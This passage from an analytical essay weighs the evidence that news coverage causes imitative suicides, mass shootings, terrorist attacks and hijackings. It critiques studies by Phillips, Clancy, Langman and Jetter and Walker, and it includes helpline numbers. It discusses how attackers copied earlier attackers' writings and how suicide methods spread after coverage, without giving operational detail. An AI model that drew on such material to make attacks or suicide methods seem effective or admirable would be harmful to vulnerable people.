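The match in location is more interesting, but it could have the same cause. A teenager is more likely than an adult to attack a school, because he spends his days there, and he is probably also more likely to admire another teenager who attacked one. A comparison with random partners of every age doesn't rule this out, so it would be better to use partners of the same age from the same country.

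On average, copiers killed ten fewer people than the attackers they copied. A simple explanation is that attackers tend to become famous because they killed unusually many people, so almost anyone compared with them will have killed fewer. Dolan mentions a more complicated explanation, "generation loss", the idea that a copy is weaker than its original.

*Tiroteos en masa y efecto imitador* (De Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil, 2025) examined 178 public mass shootings outside the United States from 1999 to 2022, each with at least four deaths. It classed 21 attackers as copycats, two of whom acted together, so about 11% of the attacks involved copying. The classification relied mostly on evidence that the attacker had studied earlier shootings while planning his own. This method could count attackers whose reading did not influence their plans, and it would miss copycats who left no record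 of their research.

The same study reports that copycats accounted for at least half of the mass shootings in seven of the nine countries where it found any copycats. This makes copycats look more common than they were overall, because it leaves out the countries without one, which had 130 of the 178 shootings. Two of the nine countries had only one shooting each.

### Cultural scripts and the terror contagion hypothesis

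Someone who has followed the news of a few school shootings knows roughly who is expected to commit one, what his grievance is and how the day ends. Clancy and colleagues call the units of shared meaning that carry such expectations cultural scripts. In their "terror contagion hypothesis", these scripts convey both a template ideology, which is the grievance and the justification for killing, and a template method, which is the kind of target and the way of attacking it.

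On this account, a contagion starts with a heavily publicised attack that conveys both. The script reaches a small population already at high risk of violence, and some of them adopt it. If their attacks kill enough people to make the news, the coverage spreads the script again. People also forget, so the contagion dies out unless new attacks renew it.

Under the hypothesis, how many people respond depends on template attractiveness, the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how far members of the population see themselves in the attacker, how notorious he seems to them, and how clear the script is. If all three are one half, template attractiveness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

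Clancy and colleagues built these steps into a computer simulation and compared ten simulated years with the historical record for three series of attacks. Each series is named here after its first attack.

| Series | Attacks: recorded | Attacks: simulated | Deaths: recorded | Deaths: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbine, 1999 | 25 | 19 | 109 | 155 |
| Virginia Tech, 2007 | 6 | 6 | 79 | 112 |
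| Oslo and Utøya, 2011 | 17 | 19 | 237 | 345 |

The simulation gets the number of attacks about right and overstates deaths by more than 40% each time. But the match on attacks is not an independent test. Nobody knows what share of people preparing an attack get as far as starting it, so the team tried 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% for each series and kept the value that best reproduced the record. That value was 20% for 1999, 50% for 2007 and 10% for 2011.

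The Virginia Tech attack killed far more people than Columbine but inspired few copies, which the paper attributes to the attacker's low attractiveness as a template. In the paper's most dramatic result, a counterfactual simulation raised that attractiveness from 12.5% to 100%, with everything else unchanged, and the number of simulated attacks rose from 6 to 159. But the team had chosen 12.5% for the historical run because of what it already believed about that series, and had given the other two series 100%. The simulation shows what the hypothesis implies, and it would give the same result if the hypothesis were false.

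The model also ties coverage to the number of deaths. A 2014 attack in Isla Vista, California, killed six people, and Clancy and colleagues count 11 incidents in the series it began. Six deaths were too few to start a contagion of that size in the simulation, so the researchers entered 13 instead. They disclose this and call their results preliminary. The case suggests that something other than the death toll made the attack influential.

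The distinction between ideology and method is more useful than the simulation. It covers attackers who take their grievance from one predecessor and their method from another, or who copy only one of the two. The same paper compared 15 American attacks from three of the series with a general set of 133 mass shootings. Racism appeared as a grievance in 8% of the general set and in at least half of the attacks in each series. The three series contain only seven, four and four attacks, and the paper acknowledges that these samples are too small to establish a difference.

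### School attacks after 1999

There is extensive evidence that Columbine influenced later attackers. In *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, Langman (2017) used attackers' statements, writings and the contents of their computers to collect 32 cases in which they acknowledged a role model or a wish for fame. He chose the clearest cases, so his collection shows what forms influence takes but not how common it is.

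Some attackers reproduced whole sentences that one of the 1999 attackers had written, and a run of identical sentences can't be a coincidence. Others copied clothing or attacked on a date that mattered to an earlier attacker, though a shared date might be a coincidence. At least three visited the site of an earlier attack before committing their own.

Mistakes in news coverage can also show where a copycat got his ideas. Early reports described the Columbine attackers as bullied outcasts taking revenge, and as members of a clique they didn't belong to. A month later, a student who shot several schoolmates in Conyers, Georgia, spoke of his kinship with that clique. Since the clique's link to Columbine was false, he must have got it from the coverage or from someone who had seen it.

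Langman found that most of these attackers were drawn to the earlier attackers as people, seeing them as heroes, allies or versions of themselves, rather than learning from them how to attack. Those who idolised earlier shooters were typically in their teens or twenties, and school shooters over 30 usually had no such role model.

He also traces sequences of attacks. One, which he describes as five "generations", runs from Columbine to Virginia Tech in 2007, Northern Illinois University in 2008, Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 and then two further attacks. However, the attackers had usually read about several earlier attacks, whereas "generations" suggests that each attack depended on the one before. The man who attacked Umpqua Community College in Oregon in 2015 was interested in Columbine, Virginia Tech and a shooting in Roanoke, Virginia, five weeks earlier. De Andrade Melo and colleagues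 found that 17 of the 21 copycats they studied outside the United States had drawn on Columbine. Many attackers therefore seem to have returned to the same source rather than each copying the previous attacker. If so, preventing one of the later attacks might not have prevented those that followed it.

Most people who plan a copycat attack never carry it out. ZME Science's *The dark connection between mass shooters and their deadly copycats* reports 74 copycat cases after Columbine, 21 of which became attacks.

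### Far-right attacks after Christchurch

The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 left a written statement that named earlier far-right attackers. Clancy and colleagues counted how often attackers cite one another in such writings. All six later attackers in their table name the Christchurch attacker, including those who attacked Poway and El Paso in 2019 and Buffalo, New York, in 2022. Of the 40 references these six made to earlier attackers, 23 were to him.

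The wording shows that the Buffalo attacker copied a passage from the Christchurch attacker, and not directly from the man behind the 2011 attacks in Norway. The passage includes a population statistic, which the Norwegian attacker gave to one decimal place. The Christchurch attacker gave it to two, and the Buffalo attacker repeated his version almost word for word, with both decimals.

Copies also came much sooner here than the eight-year average, with at least four of the six attacks occurring later in 2019. The average includes attackers who copied an attack within weeks and others who copied one from decades earlier, so it shouldn't be taken as a typical interval.

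These documents are strong evidence of what the attackers had read and whom they wanted to be associated with, but weaker evidence of why they attacked. Each man was writing for an audience and had reason to present himself as part of a movement, since that makes a lone attacker seem more important.

### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

An attacker who names an earlier attacker as his role model may never have thought of killing until he read about him, or may already have decided to kill and then taken a date, a costume and a justification from him.

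Some attackers have said that earlier attackers influenced them. A boy who stabbed fellow students in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, in 2014 wrote that his attack would never have happened without the two attackers of 1999. A boy who opened fire at a school in Reno, Nevada, in 2006 told police that because the 1999 attackers could do it, he had thought he could. These statements deserve some weight, but people are poor judges of what they would have done in other circumstances, and the first boy was writing a tribute.

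There are also signs that the intention to commit violence came before the role model. SchoolShooters.info's *Role Models, Contagions, and Copycats* suggests that a role model may legitimize an existing urge to violence by making something abhorrent seem admirable. A man who called the Columbine attackers his heroes had considered attacking a school, but in 2014 he attacked the parcel depot where he worked.

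Even an example that only legitimates an existing urge could lead to an attack, if the urge alone would not have been enough. Whether someone would have attacked anyway may also depend on which examples we imagine removing. Six of the 21 copycats studied by De Andrade Melo and colleagues had two or more models. Such a person might still have attacked if one model were removed, but might not have if he had never heard of a mass shooting.

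Quick imitations are the best candidates for attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Langman lists five boys aged 14 or 15 who attacked within two months of an incident they had mentioned, with little research or planning. The Conyers student said he had got the idea from Columbine, and he attacked exactly a month after it. He apparently had no plan before Columbine, which at the very least determined the date of his attack.

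Clancy and colleagues go much further and say that terror contagions caused 62% to 72% of the deaths in American public mass killings from 2006 to 2022. That figure counts all the deaths in every attack they suspect belonged to a contagion. It would measure the deaths caused by imitation only if none of those attackers would have killed anyone without an earlier attack to copy.

Admirers who never attack are missing from all of these collections. The British research centre CREST notes that many members of online communities devoted to the Columbine attackers sympathise with them over the bullying they supposedly suffered but don't condone the killing. Admiration could still raise the risk of an attack, even if many admirers are harmless. To test this, researchers would have to compare admirers with people who have similar grievances and troubles but no such interest, and see which group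 commits more attacks. Because attacks are so rare, they would probably have to count serious plans instead.

In threat assessment, the work of judging whether a particular person is preparing violence, a warning sign can be useful whether or not it is a cause. *The Concept of Identification in Threat Assessment* (Meloy, Mohandie and colleagues, 2015) lists the wish to imitate or surpass earlier attackers among the signs of "identification", one of eight warning behaviours.

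An easier test would use the dated diaries, search histories and messages that investigators have already collected for many attackers. If talk of killing usually appears well before any interest in a role model, the example probably affected how they attacked more than whether they did. If the interest usually appears first, that would favour the stronger claim that examples produce attacks, though a common cause such as growing despair could still have caused both.

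The total number of attacks would also help. If examples affect only the form of attacks, a rise in school shootings modelled on Columbine should come with a fall in other attacks by the same sort of people, just as a new suicide method can replace an old one. Public mass shootings are probably too rare for researchers to detect such a fall. The remaining approach is to find attacks that got more or less coverage by chance and compare what followed.

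## Is publicity the cause?

Publicity caused a death if the person would have lived had the story not run. Nobody can observe that alternative for one person, so researchers estimate it for a population. (Anyone for whom this subject is close to home can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any hour.)

Other causes could also make deaths rise after a story, but most would leave evidence that researchers can look for.

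### Shared causes and the dispute over Phillips's later studies

If a recession or some other shared cause raises both deaths and coverage, deaths should often start rising before the story runs, and also rise in places the story never reached. Phillips's 1974 study found that the increase was mostly confined to the newspaper's circulation area, which is evidence against a shared cause. If Romer is right that boys' suicides were already unusually high in the month before *13 Reasons Why* was released, that weakens the case that the series caused an increase.

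Any two things that grow over the same years will look related. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* linked online coverage of one mass shooting to the incidence of later ones, and the link remained after adjustment for the order of the incidents. But the paper notes that it could not measure the effect of social networks, which were spreading over the same period.

The calendar can be a shared cause too. Suicides and homicides vary with the day of the week, the season and public holidays, and so does television programming. After 1974, Phillips studied shorter periods and other kinds of event. He reported that homicides rose after heavyweight title fights and, with the sociologist Kenneth Bollen, that suicides rose after television news stories about suicide. In 1985, Baron and Reiss argued in *Same Time, Next Year* that such findings were artifacts of the mortality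 data, the timing of the events and the statistical methods. The title suggests a simple check, which is to repeat the analysis with each event moved to the same date a year later, when nothing happened. If deaths still seem to rise, the calendar is producing the effect.

Phillips and Bollen replied in the same issue of the journal, accusing their critics of "selective data dredging for negative findings". Both sides had a point, because a researcher using daily data can choose which events to count, how many days to wait and what to adjust for, and enough choices will make an effect appear or disappear. Phillips, for example, had found the largest rise in homicides three days after a fight, a lag that no theory had predicted.

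Kessler and Stipp showed that most of the dates in Phillips's soap-opera study were wrong. Their correction removed the evidence for an effect but didn't show that there was none. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* lists Kessler and Stipp's study among four with major methodological limitations, such as no adjustment for long-term trends. In 1986, Phillips reported that teenage suicides rose after television news stories between 1973 and 1979. Kessler, Downey and Stipp extended the series to 1984 and found no such rise after 1980.

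These later studies add little to the case for imitation. The calendar objection applies less to the 1974 study, because that study compared each month with the same month in neighbouring years.

### Timing, coroners and audiences

Newspapers report deaths, so a wave of deaths that began for some other reason will produce a wave of stories. To separate the effect of coverage on deaths from the effect of deaths on coverage, researchers can model both at once. *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) did this for public shootings and found that the influence ran almost entirely from shootings to coverage.

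In Taiwan, the timing of coverage and deaths supports the view that coverage had an effect. *The Impact of Media Reporting*, a study of a new suicide method that spread there after 2000, found that each news item about the method was followed by 16% more deaths by that method the next day. Stories about other methods were not associated with the next day's deaths by those methods. Coverage of the new method also grew fastest before the deaths peaked. After early 2002 newspapers wrote less about the method, but deaths by it stayed high. The paper suggests that people may keep using a method without continued coverage once it is well known. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because deaths could also stay high after coverage fell if something other than the newspapers were causing them.

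If news stories about suicide only hasten deaths that would have happened anyway, suicides should dip afterward. Neither Phillips's data nor the American figures for 2015 show a dip, but one would be easy to miss. Phillips found about 39 extra suicides in each month he examined. If those people would otherwise have died over the following year, the dip would be about three suicides a month, in a country that had about 1,500 a month.

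Researchers also don't know when to look for a later dip in suicides. *Suicide Contagion*, a systematic review, reports delays of three days to a month between a story and the rise in suicides. *Is the narrative the message?* notes that no known study has systematically examined whether the effect always peaks in the first weeks. A dip would also be ambiguous, because it could have another explanation. Phillips once asked whether frequent exposure to minor suicide stories might immunise people, which would also lower suicides later, and his question remains unanswered.

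Publicity could also make coroners more likely to classify ambiguous deaths as suicides. If that explained the rise, accidental and undetermined deaths would fall by the same number, so researchers can test for it by checking whether the combined total of all three categories changes. Phillips's studies of road deaths in the 1970s are evidence against this explanation, since he found that fatal crashes also increased after publicised suicides. He thought some of these crashes were disguised suicides. The same bias would also have to occur in Japan, South Korea, Austria and the United States, which certify deaths in different ways.

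National totals can't show whether the people who died had seen the story, and Baron and Reiss thought such data couldn't support claims about individuals. The six-city study, *Are News Reports of Suicide Contagious?*, reduced the problem by controlling for other media and personal influences, but it could still only match each city's deaths with its news. Interviews with survivors, like those in Hong Kong, are more direct, but people may be wrong about what influenced them.

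The 2020 meta-analysis found signs of selective publication. Researchers can remedy this by registering which stories they will study and which outcome they will measure before they count any deaths.

Studies of peer groups also have to account for the similarity between friends. *Social Aspects of Suicidal Behavior and Prevention in Early Life* reports that self-harm among friends and family predicts a young person's own self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and that up to 5% of suicides may result from clustering. But unhappy teenagers may seek each other out, and relatives share genes and a home. A fair test would use people put together by chance, such as randomly assigned college roommates. This problem hardly affects a study of a national newspaper, because readers don't choose when a celebrity dies, but it matters a great deal for any claim that online groups of admirers make their members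 dangerous.

### Newspaper strikes

A strike can stop a city's newspapers for reasons unrelated to suicide. If newspaper stories cause suicides, there should be fewer suicides during the strike.

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto was the first to use newspaper stoppages to test the effect of publicity, in *Suicide and Suggestibility* (1967). He compared the suicide rate in each of seven American cities during a complete stoppage with its average for the same dates in the previous five years. Rates did not change significantly overall, but suicides rose significantly on the Hawaiian island of Oahu.

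Most newspaper stoppages are short, which makes the comparison imprecise. Detroit then had no newspapers for 268 days, from 17 November 1967 to 10 August 1968, which Motto called the longest complete suspension in a major metropolitan area. (Domaradzki's review swaps two digits and gives 286.) This time the suicide rate was significantly lower than on the same dates in the four previous years and the following one, especially among women under 35.

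Blumenthal and Bergner repeated the test during a partial strike in New York City. Domaradzki lists their study as finding a decrease, but suicides overall did not fall significantly, and only the rate among women under 35 was lower. A result confined to one subgroup is normally suspect, but this one is harder to dismiss because an earlier study had pointed to the same subgroup.

The strikes were too small a test to detect an effect of the size Phillips measured. At the national rate of about 11 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a city of 1.5 million would have around 120 in 268 days, give or take about 11 by chance. Phillips's 2.6% effect would change that total by about three deaths, so the null results in seven cities are not evidence against him. For the same reason, the fall in Detroit was probably too large for the missing newspapers to explain alone. Television and radio kept reporting,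 and the city had been through a deadly riot four months before the stoppage began, which makes 1967 and 1968 hard to compare with other years.

### Disasters that push shootings off the news

Strikes are rare, but other chance events also change how much room the news has for a subject. Economists use such events as instrumental variables, meaning that they change the amount of coverage and affect the outcome in no other way. Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, used deaths around the world from extreme temperatures and wildfires as their instrument. When more people die in a heatwave abroad, an American news programme has less time for shootings at home.

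They measured coverage as the share of ABC's evening news taken up by segments with "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline. That share averaged 3.7%. Their outcome was the number of mass shootings over the next seven days, counting those in which at least four people were shot. The data covered 912 shootings from January 2013 to June 2016. The method has two stages.

1. Predict each day's coverage from disaster deaths on that day and the day before. Each additional unit of deaths reduced coverage by 0.133 percentage points.
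2. Compare the predicted coverage with the shootings that followed. Each additional percentage point went with 0.83 more shootings in the next week.

Both stages also adjusted for the trend over time, the weekday, the month and recent shootings. The second stage uses only the variation in coverage that moves with disasters, so a crime wave that affected both coverage and shootings should not distort the result. The result is a ratio. One unit of disaster deaths must have gone with about 0.11 fewer shootings, and dividing that by 0.133 gives 0.83.

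At the average level of coverage, 0.83 per point comes to about three shootings a week, or 55% of all mass shootings in the sample, according to the paper. The effect appeared four to ten days after the coverage and was gone after about twelve. Coverage did not predict shootings in the week before it, which gives some support to a causal interpretation. An ordinary regression, without the instrument, found no relationship.

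The published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022), kept the same programme but changed nearly everything else. It used the *USA Today* list of killings from 2006 to 2017, and its new instrument was 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic events in countries with at least 50,000 emigrants in the United States. An increase of one standard deviation in shooting news raised the number of mass shootings by about 73% of a standard deviation, and the effect faded after three or four weeks.

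### Does the instrument work only through shooting news?

Jetter and Walker found no fewer shootings on days with many disaster deaths. This suggests that attackers don't postpone an attack because a disaster fills the news, but it can't show that disasters affect violence only through coverage of shootings. Disasters also displace stories about other crimes, politics and other subjects. If any of those stories affect violence, the estimated effect of shooting coverage will include their effect.

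Weather could also bias the 2018 version. There was more than one shooting a day in summer and fewer than one every two days in January. Adjusting for the month removes the average seasonal difference but not the effect of a week of unusual weather, and extreme temperatures abroad may coincide with unusual weather in America. Leaving out disasters inside the United States made almost no difference. The 2022 instrument avoids this problem because earthquakes don't depend on the weather. Some Americans will have had relatives in the affected countries, but it is hard to see how that would prevent mass shootings.

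The 2018 instrument also depends on very few days. When Jetter and Walker removed the four days with the most disaster deaths, the F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts coverage, fell from 14 to 8.2, below the conventional minimum of ten. The printed figures suggest that all four days were close to the maximum. If so, they supplied about nine-tenths of the variation in disaster deaths. The estimated effect fell only a little, to 0.74.

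The paper's death counts can't be right. Its table implies an average of 1,000 deaths a day from heat, cold and wildfire, or 1.2 million over the sample, and no such toll occurred. If the error is in the units, it doesn't change the 0.83, because it only rescales the first stage, but it makes the data harder to check.

Changing the instrument can strengthen the evidence, since two unrelated sources of chance variation that agree are better than one. But a change can also result from trying several instruments and keeping those that work. In an earlier study of terrorism, Jetter had used deaths from disasters of every kind, which did not predict ABC's coverage (the F-statistic was 0.48). The first shootings paper used only ABC and only two of the 15 natural disaster types in its database, temperature and wildfire. Jetter and Walker had a good reason to choose ABC, because the archive held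 95% of its days and only about half of its rivals', but they give no comparable reason for choosing those two disaster types.

### Is an effect this large believable?

Taken literally, the 2018 estimate is impossible. If an average day's coverage caused three mass shootings in the following week, seven days of coverage would cause about 21, but the country had only 5.3 a week. The figure of 55% makes sense only if one evening's coverage is a proxy for coverage throughout the surrounding week. That is possible, because long disasters reduce coverage for days at a time, but the estimate would then reflect the effect of the whole week's coverage rather than one evening's.

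Even 55% is hard to believe. It would mean that more than half of mass shootings depend on how much television time other shootings got, yet The Trace notes that most get little or no national coverage. In other versions of the analysis, the share ranges from 32%, when the sample ends in 2015, to 96% for the number of people killed. If the true effect is anywhere near this size, something must offset it almost completely in the ordinary regression. Jetter and Walker suggest that political tension or a crime wave might reduce coverage of shootings while making shootings more likely, but they don't show that this happened on the necessary scale.

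The 73% in the later version is a percentage of a standard deviation, not of the number of shootings. According to an economist's blog, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, the list had at least one shooting on 265 of 4,383 days and two on nine of them, which makes 274 shootings, or 0.44 a week. If the outcome was again a seven-day count, its standard deviation would be about 0.66, and 73% of that is 0.48. One standard deviation more news would then more than double the number of shootings. The average amount of news, 490 segments in 12 years, would account for roughly a third of the shootings if each day again stands in for its week. A third is more believable than 55%, but still a very large effect for one subject on the evening news.

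In the later version, Jetter and Walker also examined why coverage matters. They found that shooting news did not affect murders in general, which counts against a broad effect on violence. Attackers did not avoid the Olympics or the Super Bowl, when they could expect less attention, so Jetter and Walker doubt that fame is the main motive. Because shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest attacks, they conclude that attackers are copying earlier ones. However, attackers who want fame may not plan around sporting events, and people who were already planning an attack may time it to an anniversary.

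Fox and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about public shootings. They did not use an instrumental variable, so a hidden factor could be masking an effect. Jetter and Walker's method handles hidden factors better, but its estimates are too large to accept as they stand. I would treat the two papers as some evidence that coverage causes shootings, and ignore the percentages.

### Al-Qaeda on American television

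The earlier study, *Terrorism and the Media* (Jetter, 2017), covered 1,849 attacks by al-Qaeda and its affiliates between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2015. More deaths from disasters predicted less coverage of al-Qaeda on CNN, NBC, CBS and Fox News, and less coverage predicted fewer attacks. One minute of coverage in a half-hour programme was associated with about one more attack in the next week. Average coverage would account for 40% to 80% of attacks, depending on the channel.

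Jetter tested whether the group was merely rescheduling attacks to suit the news. If so, more coverage should have meant fewer attacks later, but it was still associated with more attacks up to 60 days afterward. He concludes that coverage increased the total number of attacks.

The same figures also give reason to doubt that coverage caused the attacks. For CNN, each additional percentage point of coverage was associated with 0.06 more attacks a day in the first week and 0.07 more a day between days 15 and 60. An effect of one evening's news should fade within two months. Because this association didn't, it looks more like the result of something slow, such as a long campaign of attacks that happened to coincide with a period of few disasters. Jetter's regressions adjusted for the month of the year and for very recent attacks, but not for the large year-to-year changes in al-Qaeda's activity.

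His other check found no link between the coverage and attacks in the three days before it, but the margins of error were wide enough to include an effect as large as the one he reports for the days after.

Missing records could also contribute. The terrorism database relies heavily on press reports, so a disaster that crowds out other news might also keep some attacks out of the data. Jetter found no fewer recorded attacks on days with many disaster deaths, which makes this explanation less likely.

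Even if the result is right, coverage would be acting as a reward rather than as an example to copy. An organisation can attack more when it expects attention, and al-Qaeda already knew what an attack looks like without seeing one on American television.

### How strong is each body of evidence?

A 2026 hypothesis paper, *When severe violence becomes a script*, calls suicide the best-established imitation effect, and the evidence here supports that ranking. Each study of celebrity suicide leaves some rival explanation open, but none of these explanations accounts for all the results. Bias among coroners, for example, could explain a larger rise in suicides by the method in the news only if it applied to that method in particular.

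| Evidence | Did publicity cause it? | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides after a celebrity's suicide | Probably | The size, because of selective publication and uncertain baselines |
| Spread of new suicide methods | Almost certainly, for the choice of method; probably, for some additional deaths | How many people switched from other methods |
| Suicides after fiction | Unsettled | The better studies of deaths all concern one series and one release date |
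| Mass shootings within weeks of another | Possibly, but a large effect is unlikely for public shootings | Conflicting results and unbelievable estimates |
| Attacks copied from earlier ones, often years later | Almost certainly, for the form of some attacks; unknown, for their number | Whether the attackers would have killed anyway |

The instrumental-variable studies are the reason for saying that news coverage possibly causes more shootings in the short term. Without them, the main evidence would be the clustering found by Towers and colleagues, which can't show that news coverage was responsible. For a convincing test, researchers would specify the instrument, the programme and the list of shootings in advance, then apply them to years that nobody has yet analysed.

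## Examples and instructions as separate routes to harm

Publicity probably does raise suicides after a celebrity's death, but the cause could be the person in the story, the description of the method, or both. (In the United States and Canada, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, Samaritans answer on 116 123. Both lines are open day and night.)

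One way to keep the two routes apart is to split the chance that a person does harm into three factors:

chance of harm = chance of considering the act × chance of choosing it, once considered × chance of carrying it out, once chosen

Examples should act mainly on the first two factors and instructions mainly on the third. The formula is only an aid to thought. Nobody has fitted it to data, and people who act on impulse may pass through all three stages in minutes. But the idea of stages has some precedent. *Reducing Media-Induced Mass Killings*, by the behaviour analysts Meindl and Ivy (2018), treats a mass killing as the end of a sequence of thoughts and actions, which news reports can influence along the way.

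American figures give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.4 million adults, or 4%, had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and 2.7 million had made a plan. The country had about 43,000 suicides a year in the mid-2010s. If making a plan stands in for choosing, the three factors are 4%, 29% and 1.6%, which multiply to between 18 and 19 deaths per 100,000 adults. (The stand-in is crude, since some people die without having made a plan.)

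Because the factors multiply, a 10% increase in any one of them raises deaths by 10%, so a national total can't show which factor changed. Separate counts for each method are more helpful. If a story makes more people consider suicide, deaths by every method should rise, but if it only explains one method, only deaths by that method should rise.

### How an example could work

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people learn a great deal by watching what others do and what happens to them. *When severe violence becomes a script* explains that, in his theory, an observer must notice a behaviour, remember it, be able to reproduce it and have a motive to do so. Instructions mostly affect the ability to reproduce it. Bandura's 1973 book, *Aggression: A Social Learning Analysis*, includes modelling among both the origins and the instigators of aggression. Seeing someone else act can teach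 observers a new behaviour or prompt them to do something they already know how to do.

This explains how people could learn from a news story, but not why almost none of the millions who see it copy the act. Meindl and Ivy (2017), in *Mass shootings*, call "contagion" a convenient metaphor that doesn't explain how behaviour spreads. They propose "generalized imitation" instead, meaning a learned tendency to copy other people, including in acts the person has never copied before. Another reason to prefer "imitation", given in *Suicide and Youth*, a review of risk factors, is that "contagion" suggests people who catch the behaviour can't decide for themselves.

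One of several proposed reasons why some examples attract imitators is that people identify with the person. *The Cultural Dynamics of Copycat Suicide* describes two habits that are usually useful, copying people of high status and copying people like oneself. A successful person's behaviour has often served him well, and someone similar probably faces similar problems, so copying either saves trial and error. On this account, suicide after a celebrity's death is a terrible result of a habit that usually helps. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. The larger effect found for entertainers' deaths may come from how researchers chose their cases, and the rise in American suicides after Robin Williams's death in 2014 was larger among people aged 30 to 44 than among people of his own age.

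Stories may also make an act seem an acceptable way to deal with trouble. *Suicide and Youth* reports that young people are more likely to imitate suicidal behaviour when others present it as understandable or brave. For violence, PsyPost's *Study suggests mass shootings can inadvertently promote the idea of using guns* describes research that looked for an increase in violent ideas. The researcher, Leander, calls the findings preliminary and says many other factors would have to be involved before such ideas led to behaviour.

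A third proposal is that a report brings a method to mind, or increases its "cognitive availability", as Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues call it. A reader may have known about a method for years and think of it now only because it is in the news. The reader may then be more likely to choose the method, even though the report has not made them more able to use it.

For mass killers, the example may also offer a reward. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* argues that someone who wants fame but has no realistic way of earning it can learn from coverage that killing brings attention. It adds that would-be attackers also learn from the media how difficult an attack would be, so they get some practical information along with the prospect of fame.

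These mechanisms are hard to tell apart because identification, normalisation and availability all predict more suicides after a celebrity's suicide. The criminologist Ray Surette doubts that examples supply much motivation. *When severe violence becomes a script* summarises his view as "offenders take instructions from criminogenic media more than they take motivations". In his research, a minority of prisoners said they had tried a crime they had seen depicted, and they had usually taken technique from the depiction. He concludes that copying is more common in property crime, where a technique is useful, than in violence that expresses a feeling.

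That is a serious objection to treating examples as a separate danger. But prisoners may recognise where they learned a technique more easily than where they got the desire to commit a crime. In Surette's account, the media also supply a crime's target and timing. Target and timing are part of choosing an act, and a person can copy them without becoming any more capable of carrying it out.

### Sorting the suicide evidence

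The findings on suicide can be sorted by whether the publicity shows someone's act and whether it adds practical information.

| | Little new information about how | New information about how |
|---|---|---|
| Shows someone's act | Familiar method after a celebrity's death: suicides up about 13%, and suicides by the same method up about 30% | New method in the news: in Hong Kong, deaths by the method rose from 1 in 1997 to 149 in 1999 |
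| Shows nobody's act | General reporting: no detectable change per additional article | The manual of 1991: deaths by one recommended method up 31%, no clear change in the total |

Celebrity suicides give the best evidence that examples matter apart from instructions. The 30% figure applies only to familiar methods, so few readers probably needed the news to learn that the method existed. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also point out that the total number of suicides rose, which suggests an influence beyond knowledge of the method. But a report can add detail about a familiar method, and the studies didn't measure how much detail the reports contained.

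In the United States in late 2014, suicides by methods other than the reported one rose by 3.1%. If the news had led 3.1% more people to consider suicide and changed nothing else, it would explain about 520 of the 1,841 excess deaths. The other 1,300 or so are specific to the reported method. Instructions could explain them, but so could the news bringing a familiar method to mind. The example may also have caused more than 520 deaths, because some of the people who used the reported method may not have been considering suicide until they heard the news.

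The manual comes closest to instructions alone, but still not very close, because readers of a best-selling book that recommends a way to die also learn that other people approve. Anyone who bought it for its advice had probably already begun to consider suicide, so one would expect it to change the choice of method more than the number of deaths. The unchanged total is consistent with that, but yearly totals vary too much to test it.

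New methods produced by far the largest increases. These increases are also the hardest to interpret, because the reports described both a person and a method. *Forensic psychiatry in the age of the internet* similarly says that a detailed report of a mass shooting can both provide technical information and raise the perpetrator's social status.

General reporting doesn't really belong in the cell for articles with neither an example nor instructions, because many of the articles describe a person or a method. The Austrian articles built around statistics or expert opinion fit that cell better, and the slight rise in suicides after them, if real, would be an example of an attention hazard.

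Comparing one cell with another can't show how much the example and the instructions each contribute, because the studies come from different countries and decades and measure different things. A fair comparison would need reports of the same death with and without the method. Researchers couldn't ethically assign those reports at random, but editors covering the same death already differ on whether to include the method. Researchers could compare regions where the main outlets left it out with regions where they printed it.

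### Hijackings that succeeded and hijackings that failed

Aircraft hijackings offer a sharper comparison, because failed ones also make the news and show the public much of what successful ones do about how to attempt a hijacking. If coverage led to more hijackings mainly by teaching a technique or giving people the idea, failed hijackings should inspire new attempts too.

Holden tested this in 1986 using hijackings in the United States from 1968 to 1972. He separated hijackers who wanted to be flown somewhere from those who made other demands, mostly for money. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) gives his results.

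| Purpose | Further attempts incited by each success | Median delay | Share of all attempts due to contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.75 | 60 days | 53% |
| Extortion | 2 | 44 days | 85% |

Successful hijackings incited further attempts, but only of the same kind. A successful hijacking for transport was not followed by more hijackings for extortion, which might have happened if the news had only made lawlessness in the air seem normal. Failed hijackings incited no further attempts, and American hijackers didn't respond to hijackings abroad.

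This fits the idea that people copy acts they expect to benefit from. Dugan and colleagues treat hijacking as attractive when the chance of success times the benefit is greater than the chance of failure times the harm to the hijacker. Of reported hijackings, only successful ones raise the apparent chance of success.

It also means that the third factor affects the first two. Making an act harder can make it a less attractive example. Holden's extortion figures imply that about 43% of attempts succeeded (0.85 ÷ 2). If more than half had succeeded, each attempt would have incited more than one other on average, and the wave would have kept growing. In early 1973 American airports introduced metal detectors and police at the gates, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of successfully hijacking a typical flight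 from an American airport then fell from 30% to 5%. If each success still incited two attempts, the average attempt would have incited only 0.1 others.

Holden's comparison of successful and failed hijackings has an advantage over several of the studies of mass shootings. If hijackings had come in a wave for some unrelated reason, the failed ones would have seemed contagious too. But he can't rule out that successful hijackings got more coverage, or that a period of weak security produced both the successes and the later attempts.

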